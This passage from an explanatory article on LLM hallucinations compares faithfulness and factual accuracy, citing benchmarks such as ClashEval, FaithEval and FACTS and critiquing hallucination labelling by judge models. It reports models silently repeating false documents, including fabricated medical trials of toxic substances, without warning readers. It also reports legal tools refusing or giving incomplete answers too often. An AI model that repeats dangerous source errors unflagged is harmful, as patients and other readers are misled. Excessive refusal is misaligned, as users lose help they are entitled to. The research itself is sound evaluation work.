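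It is also unclear whether creativity has to come with factual errors. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) introduces a benchmark that scores "intelligent" and "defective" hallucinations separately. It finds that the two don't simply rise together, which suggests that developers may be able to encourage original ideas without accepting more errors.

### "Valuable hallucinations"

Chen and Wang (2025), in *Valuable Hallucinations*, try to define which hallucinations are worth having. Let *p* be the set of propositions that are true of the world now, and *q* the set of propositions that could become true. They define valuable hallucinations as

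¬*p* ∩ *q*,

that is, whatever isn't true now but could be. One of their examples is a design for a building that doesn't exist but that somebody could build.

The definition is too broad, because many useless falsehoods could also become true. For example, a chatbot might tell a traveller that a train leaves at 9:15 when it leaves at 9:05. The railway could later change the departure time to 9:15, but the traveller would still have missed the train. Chen and Wang say that people should judge value through feedback, but the formula doesn't include that judgement. The building design has the same problem as the protein, because it is a proposal, not a false claim.

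In Chen and Wang's main example, a user asks a chatbot to explain how "CCCC formulas", which don't exist, are used in chemistry. It replies that the letters stand for "Concentration, Composition, Cross-Interaction, and Curvature" and explains how chemical engineers use the formulas. Chen and Wang consider this answer valuable because it is internally consistent and might inspire new research. A chemist who knew that it was invented could perhaps treat it as a suggestion, but a student who asked in order to learn chemistry would be misinformed.

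They also report that a better prompt increases the share of hallucinations that are valuable. They put 450 questions to the model Qwen2.5, first with a plain prompt and then with one that told it to explain its reasoning, state its confidence and cite relevant information.

| | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with hallucinations | 124 | 101 |
| Valuable hallucinations | 8 | 8 |
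| Valuable share of hallucinations | 6.45% | 7.92% |

The number of valuable hallucinations didn't change, and their share rose only because the total fell. The experiment therefore shows that the prompt reduced errors, which is useful, but not that it made the remaining ones more valuable. The model's stated confidence had almost no correlation (0.009) with whether its answers contained hallucinations, so users couldn't have used it to identify them.

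### A check before anyone believes it

In each of the convincing cases, something keeps people from believing the false content. HyDE uses an invented passage only to find real documents. A laboratory test shows whether a designed protein folds as predicted. Fiction is labeled so that readers don't take it as fact.

The earlier calculation for additions shows why a check makes so much difference. Without one, suggestions pay under the same condition, *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*), where *p* is now the chance that a suggestion is good, *b* is what a good one is worth and *c* is what a bad one costs. Now add a test that costs *t*, passes every good suggestion, and lets through a fraction *ε* of the bad ones. The average effect becomes

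*pb* − (1 − *p*)*εc* − *t*,

which is positive only if

*p* > (*εc* + *t*) / (*b* + *εc*).

If a bad suggestion does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, an untested suggestion is worth using only when its chance of being good is above 90%. A test that catches 99% of bad suggestions, and takes effort equal to a hundredth of a good suggestion's benefit, lowers that threshold to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a laboratory can reasonably try many designs that fail, while a patient can't safely act on many false statements about medication.

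Checking the results makes false content less dangerous, but it doesn't make the content useful. For example, nobody has to believe the wrong descriptions of molecules, and a drug company would test any promising compound before giving it to people. But the descriptions did little to improve the predictions, and accurate text usually improved them more.

The content also has to be checked before anyone relies on it. The student who asks about CCCC formulas has no later step that would catch the error. A similar problem may arise when developers train models on the models' own unchecked output. The title of *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) describes this risk.

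## What should a model follow when its source is wrong?

When a source contains an error, a model that repeats the error gives a false answer, while correcting it makes the answer unfaithful to the source. In experiments, models have often followed the source, usually without warning the reader. For most readers, the best answer would report the source's claim and point out the error. That only works if the model notices the error. In some tasks, such as translation, readers need the error left in place.

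### Why a short answer can't meet both standards

A summary that repeats a misprinted year of birth from its source is faithful but false. *FaithBench* gives an example of the opposite case. If a passage states that "water has a smell", a summary that calls water odourless is a hallucination, although it is true.

A true addition never forces a choice between faithfulness and factuality, because a writer can satisfy both by leaving it out. A summariser could leave out the claim about water too, but that doesn't help a user who has asked whether water smells, and any short answer would be either unfaithful to the source or false.

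A longer answer can do better, such as "According to the passage, water has a smell, but in fact it is odourless." The first half is both faithful and true, because it is a claim about the passage. The second half is true but contradicts the passage, so a faithfulness checker that splits the answer into claims would mark it as an intrinsic hallucination and penalise the most informative answer.

### Two benchmarks that reward opposite answers

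Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. The models answered first without a document and then with one that contained an answer. The researchers had altered many of these documents, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with similar, invented or comical ones. For example, "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

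The first two columns of figures cover cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong. The last column covers the reverse.

| Model | Followed the wrong document | Kept its own right answer | Followed the right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
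| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

Only the two OpenAI models overrode their own correct knowledge over 60% of the time, though the paper's abstract reports this figure for models in general. Claude Opus followed wrong documents about half as often as GPT-4o and accepted correct ones just as often, so a model can resist wrong documents without ignoring correct ones.

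In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 18 models but scored the opposite behaviour as correct. For about 1,000 school science questions, they had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer. One passage claims that wood contains iron-like compounds and that shipbuilders used magnetised timber, to support the answer that a branch floats because wood is magnetic. The prompt told models to use only the information in the passage, so the false answer counted as correct.

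GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly without a passage. When given a passage with a false answer, it gave that answer only 47.5% of the time, although people could find it 95% of the time in a sample. Ming and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness, which is fair given the instruction, but on ClashEval the true answer would have counted as correct.

GPT-4o therefore seems to follow false sources too often on ClashEval and too rarely on FaithEval. The results are compatible, because ClashEval's questions are mostly about obscure facts and many of its false answers are plausible, while FaithEval requires models to accept absurd claims about familiar things.

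### Newer models also follow false documents

Those models date from 2024. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 450 questions, mostly about creative works. Each question came after one false sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

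These rates include questions that a model couldn't have answered by itself, where following the document is reasonable, so they don't show that newer models are more gullible than GPT-4o. But even for the third of subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, four of the five models followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time. The scoring searched each answer for the names, so it can't reliably recognise an answer that gave the false name and then corrected it.

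Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, looked for such warnings directly. They took 203 questions that compare medical treatments, each with reports of clinical trials, and replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas or heroin. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly drew the same conclusions as they had for the real treatments, and none refused to answer.

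When models were given the false trials, up to 80% of their answers about toxic substances gave no hint that anything was wrong. Explicit objections were rare, though one answer questioned an article that included cocaine in an HIV treatment. Other answers tried to make sense of the odd details, including one that suggested "SIM card" might mean a flat and possibly absorbable material.

Reporting a better outcome for the bowling ball is defensible, because the questions asked what "these studies" showed and the studies did show that. Omitting a warning is harder to defend, because a patient could take the answer as advice.

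### What changes the choice

Wu and colleagues measured the probability each model gave its own answer before seeing the document. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

Jeripity Venkata found that a model's confidence mattered more after it had already answered. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered first and then saw the false sentence, introduced as a new, conflicting source, it followed the sentence 85.1% of the time instead of 99.1%. Models also followed false sentences less often on famous subjects. Llama 4 Maverick did so for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects and 53.8% of the best known.

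A model that resists its source doesn't always know better. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, reports that documents were least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or are in dispute. This is unfortunate, since an up-to-date document is most useful for facts that change. Jeripity Venkata measured change by the number of edits to a subject's database entry and found no similar effect, but most of those questions concerned facts that don't change, such as who directed a film.

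Models in ClashEval followed a document less often the further its answer was from the one they gave without it. For example, Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee in 1976, but GPT-4o answered 1975 without a document. It answered 1965 when a document gave that year, but still answered 1975 when the document gave 1899 or 2053.

Whether a model follows a false document also depends on how consistent the document is with itself. Jeripity Venkata uses this to explain why two earlier studies disagreed. In one, researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, and models kept their own answers about 47% of the time. In the other, the false passages were fluent and written from scratch, and models followed them about 96% of the time. A swapped name can clash with the rest of its passage, which gives the model a clue that the name is wrong.

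But an authoritative format can outweigh a claim's absurdity, as in the bowling ball example. Mo and colleagues traced how the small model Qwen2.5-7B represented the word "toaster" as the model read false trial reports. After about six mentions, a classifier could no longer distinguish the toaster from a real treatment. This didn't happen when they scattered the word through unrelated sentences from medical trials.

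Wu and colleagues compared a strict prompt that told GPT-4 to rely only on the document with a loose one that asked it to use reasonable judgement. GPT-4 followed the document less under the loose prompt, especially when it was confident of its own answer.

Newer models also respond to instructions, but some do so much more than others. The five models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed the false sentence nearly 100% of the time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Jeripity Venkata also cites a test in which GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer questions from its own knowledge, and a plausible contradicting document cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%.

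General advice to be sceptical helped less. Mo and colleagues gave their models such a prompt, but replacing the real treatment with a false one raised the share of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points in every model.

### What a single score hides in legal research

Commercial legal research tools search a database of cases and statutes and then write an answer with citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked three of these tools 202 legal questions and graded the answers by hand on two scales.

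The first is correctness. An answer is correct, incorrect or a refusal. The second is groundedness, which they assessed only for correct answers. Suppose the answer is that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, which is correct:

- If it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established this, it is *grounded*.
- If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about something else, it is *misgrounded*.
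- If it cites nothing, it is *ungrounded*.

They then combined the scales into three results. An answer is accurate if it is correct and grounded, hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it is ungrounded or a refusal. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
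| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate answers. Ask Practical Law AI searched a much smaller collection of documents and often couldn't provide an answer.

The hallucination rate also combines errors with different consequences. A lawyer who receives the right rule with the wrong citation can find the mistake by opening the case, and still knows the correct rule. A false rule with a real citation is more dangerous. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* as support for the opposite of what the court decided.

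Even the two separate scales have no category for an answer that is faithful but false. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool had followed the source it cited, a later case that is still valid but describes the old standard. Magesh and colleagues label this answer incorrect, as they do the misreading of *Robers*. But the misreading calls for a model that reads cases better, while the outdated standard calls for a system that checks whether a rule is still in force.

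GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article on the legal research website LLRX. The tests took place between March and May 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the products appear to have been older versions. The scores are therefore a poor guide to today's tools, but the problem with a single score remains.

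### Follow, correct, flag or refuse

A model that suspects an error in its source has four options.

| Policy | Answer about water | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Follow silently | "Water has a smell." | Translation, transcripts, formal records, fiction |
| Correct silently | "Water is odourless." | Quick factual questions where the user didn't choose the source |
| Follow and flag | "According to the passage, water has a smell, but in fact it is odourless." | Most summaries, research and advice |
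| Refuse | "I can't answer this reliably from the passage." | High-stakes questions where the model can't tell which is right |

**Following silently** is right when the task is to convey what someone else said. A translator who corrected a politician's false statistic would misrepresent the speech. Magesh and colleagues judged legal research tools against the law as it stands, but they think tools for summarising documents or analysing contracts should be judged against the document. Liu and colleagues give priority to the article for a summary and to real-world facts for an open question. For answers based on retrieved documents, their example gives priority to the documents, but it also assumes the documents are correct.

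There is also a statistical case for trusting documents. Suppose that a document is right with probability *r*, that the model's own answer is right with probability *p*, and that the two are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, the odds that it is the model are

*p*(1 − *r*) : *r*(1 − *p*).

The model should therefore override the document only if *p* > *r*. If 95% of documents are right and the model's own answer has an 80% chance of being right, the odds that the model is right and the document wrong, rather than the reverse, are 0.04 to 0.19. The document is nearly five times as likely to be the one that is right. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of questions correctly without a document and 94.1% with a correct one, so relying on documents was reasonable in general.

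These probabilities depend on the claim. A document that gives ten times the usual dose of a drug is much less likely to be right than a typical document, and a model can assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that water is odourless.

**Correcting silently** suits a user who wants to know when a politician was born and doesn't care which web page the system found. But it hides that the source is unreliable, and any citation to that source would be misgrounded. If the model is wrong, it also replaces the source's true answer with a false one.

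Wu and colleagues tested an automatic version of this policy. It compares how confident the model is with and without the document, relative to its usual confidence in each setting, and keeps the more confident answer. For GPT-4o, the rate of following a wrong document when the model knew better fell from about 61% to 21%. The rate of ignoring a right document when the model was wrong rose from about 4% to 17%. (The paper's own figures are half as large, because it reports each error as a share of both kinds of case together.)

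Whether this is an improvement depends on how often documents are wrong. Let *f* be the share of these disagreements in which the document is the one at fault. The method reduces errors if

(0.61 − 0.21)*f* > (0.17 − 0.04)(1 − *f*),

which means that *f* has to be above about 25%. ClashEval contains far more wrong documents than a normal search would return, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so the method could do more harm than good with a reliable collection.

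Flagging a suspected error in the source lets the reader decide what to believe, and if the model is wrong, the reader has only read an extra sentence. Flagging should probably be the default when the model has good reason to doubt the source and the user hasn't asked for an exact rendering.

The main risk is false alarms. In another part of FaithEval, Ming and colleagues told models to answer "conflict" if the documents disagreed. Adding this instruction to questions with ordinary, consistent documents lowered accuracy from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

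A warning may also do little to change the model's conclusion. Mo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash point out implausible evidence to two small models. In another test, the small models answered from their own knowledge, then saw that answer next to the evidence. Both methods made the models mention the problem more often, but the models still tended to accept the evidence. Larger models might make better use of such warnings.

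**Refusing** makes sense when a wrong answer could injure someone and the model can't determine whether the source or its own memory is wrong. But refusing also withholds any correct information the model has, so it is a poor response to an obvious error. Someone who asks about a trial of mustard gas as a medicine needs to be told that it is a poison. Refusing too readily also makes a tool less useful, as with Ask Practical Law AI, where 62% of answers were incomplete.

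### Does training for one standard harm the other?

When a document is wrong and the answer has to be short, a model must trade faithfulness to the document against factual accuracy. A model that gives more of the false answers that FaithEval scores as correct will give fewer true answers to the same questions. It is less clear whether improving a model's faithfulness or accuracy also makes it worse in other cases.

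Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, found that several methods for making models more truthful made Llama 2 chat models worse at following a prompt. Of these methods, DoLa and ICD adjust the probabilities of the next word, while ITI and TruthX alter the model's internal activations.

Researchers tested whether the models still followed what they read by giving them invented facts and asking questions that depended on those facts. For example, one prompt states that Stan Lee created the television programme *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the US is German, then asks for the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen. Stan Lee's wife was a US citizen, so the expected answer is German.

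The table gives results for the smaller model. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and FActScore checks the individual facts in longer answers.

| Method | TruthfulQA | FActScore | Questions with invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 63.8 | 68.5 |
| DoLa | 60.8 | 61.3 | 52.3 |
| ICD | 69.1 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| ITI | 54.7 | 62.4 | 51.9 |
| TruthX | 73.9 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

Some of the loss on the invented facts was a side effect that brought no gain in truthfulness. TruthX had the largest loss on the invented facts and the largest gain on TruthfulQA, which fits a direct trade-off. But ITI lowered the model's score on the invented facts by 16.6 points while leaving its TruthfulQA score almost unchanged and slightly lowering its FActScore.

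Bi and colleagues also found that the methods made words from the invented facts less probable and words from the models' own knowledge more probable, which supports their view that the models had become overconfident. But answering the questions takes several steps of reasoning, so the methods may also have weakened the models' reasoning. None of the methods retrains the model, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so we can learn little from these results about how training affects current models.

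Mo and colleagues saw a hint of the opposite effect. They compared HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model trained to reason before answering, with the general model it was built from. Reading individual cases, they found that the extra training had improved the medical model's reasoning about evidence but made it rely more on whatever evidence it was given, especially when the "treatment" was an everyday object. The comparison doesn't show whether the model became less accurate without documents.

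Developers can try to teach a model both when to rely on its documents and when to rely on its memory. *ReCon* (2026) describes a training method that first asks the model each question without documents. If the answer is right, some examples supply only documents that contradict it. If the answer is wrong, the examples always include one document that supports the correct answer, sometimes with up to three that conflict with it. A model can't do well on this mixture by always relying on the documents or always relying on its memory.

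## Do hallucination benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Some hallucination benchmarks don't measure what they claim to. Researchers often present a benchmark as a count of false answers when its labels count answers that go beyond a short reference. Valjakka and colleagues compared such labels with human judgments. People found hallucinations in 51% of one model's 300 answers, while GPT-5.4, told to check the same answers against the references, found them in 99%. Leading tests of newer models define their standards more clearly, but one prominent suite reports both faithfulness to a document and knowledge of the world as "factuality", even though a model can rank near the top on one and near the bottom on the other.

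### How a program labels an answer

Building a hallucination detector requires a large set of answers labeled as hallucinated or not. Researchers usually start from a dataset of questions with short reference answers. A language model answers the questions, and a program labels each answer by comparing it with the reference.

For example, one question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model replied with a 19-word sentence that named Melbourne and added, also correctly, that it is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria.

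The simplest programs measure word overlap. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Here that is the single word "Melbourne", which is 1/19 of the answer and all of the reference. The usual formula combines the two shares:

2 × (1/19) × 1 / (1/19 + 1) = 0.10.

Valjakka and colleagues list earlier studies that accepted an answer only if it scored above a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.5. Under either cut-off, the sentence about Melbourne counts as a hallucination, and so does "Sydney", which scores 0. Those studies may have had shorter answers, for which such cut-offs make more sense.

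An entailment classifier estimates whether the answer follows from the reference. It can recognise a paraphrase, but if the reference is only "Melbourne", an added detail about Victoria doesn't follow from it. Like word overlap, this method compares the answer only with the reference, so it can't distinguish a true extra detail from a false one.

A language model can also serve as the judge. It takes the question, the reference, the answer and a definition of hallucination as input, and outputs a label. Because the model can use information from its training, the prompt has to specify whether to judge faithfulness to the reference or factuality.

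### Where the two standards disagree

Valjakka and colleagues write the standards as two formulas. Let *a* be the answer, *R* the reference and *c* a single claim in the answer. As before, *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference supports the claim, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that it contradicts it. A label of 1 means "hallucinated". The faithfulness label is

*y*_faith(*a*, *R*) = 1 if ∃*c* ∈ claims(*a*): *R* ⊭ *c*, and 0 otherwise.

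In words, a single claim that the reference doesn't support is enough. The factual-correctness label is

*y*_fact(*a*, *R*) = 1 if ∃*c* ∈ claims(*a*): *R* ⊨ ¬*c* ∨ (verifiable(*c*) ∧ ¬true(*c*)), and 0 otherwise.

Here the answer must contain a claim that contradicts the reference, or a false specific claim, such as a wrong name or date. The table applies both formulas to the question about the Yarra. The second answer is a shortened version of the model's real answer, and the others are invented.

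| Answer | Faithfulness label | Factual-correctness label |
|---|---|---|
| "Melbourne" | 0 | 0 |
| "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria" | 1 | 0 |
| "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland" | 1 | 1 |
| "Sydney" | 1 | 1 |
| "I am not sure" | 0 | 0 |

The labels differ only for the second answer, which is correct and adds a true detail. The case for penalising a true addition is much weaker here than in summarisation, where the summary is supposed to represent its source document. The reference answer, "Melbourne", is only an answer key, and nobody asked the model to answer in one word.

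The second formula counts an answer that contradicts the reference as hallucinated even if the reference is wrong, so it doesn't purely measure truth. A model would lose points for correctly contradicting the dataset.

### Comparing the labels with human judgment

To find out what criterion automatic labels are based on in practice, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions, about 100 each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require several facts) and TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions). Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, for a total of 900 answers.

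One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, checking the reference first, then Wikipedia or a web search if the reference wasn't enough. This annotator found hallucinations in 401 answers. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 90.3% of those.

Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

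κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The scale is the same as for Fleiss' kappa, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The two people reached 0.808.

GPT-5.4's labels for Mistral-7B's answers show why the correction matters. With a prompt that asked for faithfulness, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of the 300 answers as hallucinated. The human annotator had labelled 153 that way, including none of the three that GPT-5.4 accepted, so the two agreed on 156 answers, or 52%. By chance they would have agreed on

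0.51 × 0.99 + 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.5098.

Kappa is therefore (0.52 − 0.5098) / (1 − 0.5098) = 0.021. GPT-5.4's labels contained almost no information about which answers were false.

### Changing the definition in the prompt

The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that contradicted the reference or wasn't supported by it, and instructed the judge not to use outside knowledge. A second prompt defined hallucination by factual correctness and stated that correct details missing from the reference didn't count. With this second prompt, GPT-5.4's kappa on Mistral-7B's answers rose from 0.021 to 0.619.

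The table shows all seven judges, with kappas averaged over the three answering models. A false alarm is an acceptable answer (out of 499) that the judge labelled as hallucinated, and a miss is a hallucinated answer (out of 401) that it accepted.

| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual prompt | False alarms, before → after | Misses, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
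| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.72 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.65 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 0.33 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

With the factual prompt, every judge raised fewer false alarms but missed more hallucinations. This tradeoff was worthwhile for most judges, but Llama-3-8B became far too lenient and missed 65% of the hallucinated answers. All seven judges had passed a check on six simple cases, including one with a true extra detail. Evidently, a small model that can follow a rule on easy examples can't always apply it to longer, messier answers.

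The factual prompt was also longer and laid out the decision step by step, which might have helped by itself. Valjakka and colleagues tested this by writing a short and a step-by-step version of each definition for GPT-5-mini. The table gives kappa across all 900 answers.

| Definition | Short prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

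Changing the definition greatly affected agreement in both formats. Adding steps had little effect on agreement under the factual prompt and lowered it under the faithfulness prompt, presumably because the judge applied the unwanted standard more thoroughly.

Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, but it may have followed the faithfulness prompt less literally than GPT-5.4. The prompt told judges to count unsupported claims as hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mostly did so, while Claude reached high agreement with the factual labels partly by accepting many details that the reference didn't support. Claude therefore wasn't necessarily the better judge. If people had labelled the answers for faithfulness, GPT-5.4 might have agreed more closely with those labels than Claude did. Valjakka and colleagues leave that comparison to future work and don't identify why the two models differ.

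A stronger judge can't remove the risk of a vague or mistaken prompt. Two of the most capable judges in the study gave the most different results under the same faithfulness prompt.

### Overlap and entailment

The methods that don't use a language model as judge agreed less with the human labels than the best judges did. The entailment classifier, a version of the 11-billion-parameter T5 model, had kappas between 0.025 and 0.053 at the standard cut-off. Between 98.3% and 99.4% of its errors were false alarms, and it rejected 468 of the 499 acceptable answers.

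True additions probably don't explain all of these. If the reference is the single word "Melbourne", even the sentence "The River Yarra flows through Melbourne" doesn't follow from it, because the reference leaves out the question. A very lenient cut-off of 0.01, chosen using the human labels, raised kappa only to between 0.217 and 0.395.

ROUGE-L mostly made the opposite error. Its best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 or 0.5 used in the earlier studies. A cut-off that low accepts long correct answers but also many false ones that share a few words with the reference. With cut-offs chosen on separate answers, ROUGE-L's kappa was between 0.353 and 0.473. BERTScore, which compares word meanings, did about as well.

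Entailment had done best in Maynez and colleagues' study of summaries, but the classifier there checked each summary against a whole article rather than a short answer key.

### Deleting the extra details

If true additions cause the false alarms, removing the additions should eliminate the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues tested this with 140 answers that both annotators had accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced each answer to its core by only deleting words. People then checked whether each core still gave the same answer to the question, and rejected two. The average length of the remaining 138 answers fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

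With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini labelled 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones as hallucinated. The label changed from hallucinated to acceptable for 45 answers, including the one about Melbourne, and from acceptable to hallucinated for 4.

This is better evidence than the comparison of prompts, because the judge and its instructions stayed the same. It shows that the extra text caused more than half of these false alarms. Some of that text, such as a chatbot's remark that it is an AI and has no opinions, was not factual detail. The remaining 23.2% may have other causes, or the cuts may have left some elaboration behind, since the people checking the cuts were told to ignore any that remained.

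Some "false alarms" may also be real errors that the human annotator missed. The three best judges, using the factual prompt, disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of the shortest answers and on 18–19% of the longest complete ones. Long answers contain more claims, which makes them harder for both people and models to check. The annotators didn't record how often they consulted outside sources.

### What wrong labels do to a benchmark

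Suppose a researcher tested detectors of false answers against GPT-5.4's faithfulness labels for Mistral-7B's answers. A perfect detector would flag only the 153 answers that contained hallucinations, and it would agree with the labels on just 52% of the answers. A useless detector that flagged every answer would agree on 99%.

The labels distorted comparisons between the answering models less. The human annotator found the fewest hallucinations in Gemma-2-9B's answers (38.0%), then Llama-3-8B's (44.7%) and Mistral-7B's (51.0%). All four OpenAI and Anthropic judges ranked the three models in this order with either prompt, although GPT-5.4's faithfulness labels gave rates of 79%, 81% and 99%. With only three models, this is weak evidence that the labels rank models reliably, and a model that gave accurate but wordy answers could easily be ranked too low.

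A benchmark can also mishandle "I don't know" answers. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a separate task from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought hallucination and uncertainty should be distinguished, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated recent hallucination detectors, the detectors flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. If a benchmark counts "I am not sure" as a hallucination, such a detector gets credit for flagging answers that already express uncertainty, while missing errors that readers have no warning about.

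Valjakka and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers state their standard in the paper, write it into the judge's prompt, and check the labels against a small human-labelled set that uses the same standard. Faithfulness is often the right standard for summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, and Valjakka and colleagues don't argue that factual correctness is always the right one.

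### Tests of faithfulness to a document

FACTS Grounding, a leading test of this kind, is one of four benchmarks on which *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 models. Each FACTS Grounding prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request such as a question or a call for a summary, and an instruction to use only the document.

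Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check whether the document supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim makes the whole response "not accurate", even if that claim is true. This is reasonable given the instruction, but the result is called a "factuality score", which readers could easily mistake for a measure of truth.

A model could do well on such a test by saying almost nothing. If asked why a company's revenue fell, it might reply that the company "faced challenges". The judges therefore also check whether the response meets the request, and they count it as inaccurate if it doesn't.

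The other FACTS tests apply different standards. In the image test, a response fails if it leaves out essential facts or contradicts the image, common knowledge or a human-written list of facts. An extra detail is acceptable unless it contradicts one of these. The same true addition could therefore pass one test and fail another, and both results go into a single average.

Cheng and colleagues compared the grounding judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published percentages imply the following counts.

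| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught, out of 68 | Grounded responses wrongly rejected, out of 252 | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |

A judge that approved every response would have agreed with people 78.8% of the time, more often than either judge did, but it would have caught no hallucinations. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge handles each of the two classes.

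Errors at these rates would also limit how high a model can score. On average the two judges approved 78% of the grounded responses and 42% of the ungrounded ones. If a share *g* of a model's responses were grounded, and every response met the request, its expected score would be

0.78*g* + 0.42(1 − *g*).

A perfect model would score only 78%. Two of the 15 models scored below 42%, so the real error rates must vary between models, though unhelpful responses may explain part of the low scores. The published margins of about two points reflect only the limited number of prompts, so they understate the uncertainty.

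Cheng and colleagues used two models as judges because models tend to favour their own output. Both judges were also among the models tested, and they came second and third. The ranking alone can't show whether they favoured their own output.

Vectara's hallucination leaderboard also tests faithfulness, by having models summarise passages. The original version scores the summaries with Vectara's own classifier. When it announced a new version, Vectara said it needed a richer dataset and an updated method because the best models had bunched together at the top of the old one.

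*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes another leaderboard, judged by a model called FaithJudge. FaithJudge uses hallucinations that people have labelled in other models' responses to the same articles. It agreed with people notably more often than existing automatic methods. But the benefit depends on which additions people had labelled as errors, a choice that also changed the ranking of models in FaithBench.

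### Tests of knowledge

Other benchmarks consist of factual questions with no accompanying document. A well-known example is SimpleQA, a set of short questions that OpenAI released in 2024. FACTS Parametric is similar, with 2,104 questions that reflect what people search for, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer, so the facts were probably in the models' training data. To keep the test hard, Cheng and colleagues removed any question that at least one of five open-weight models could answer.

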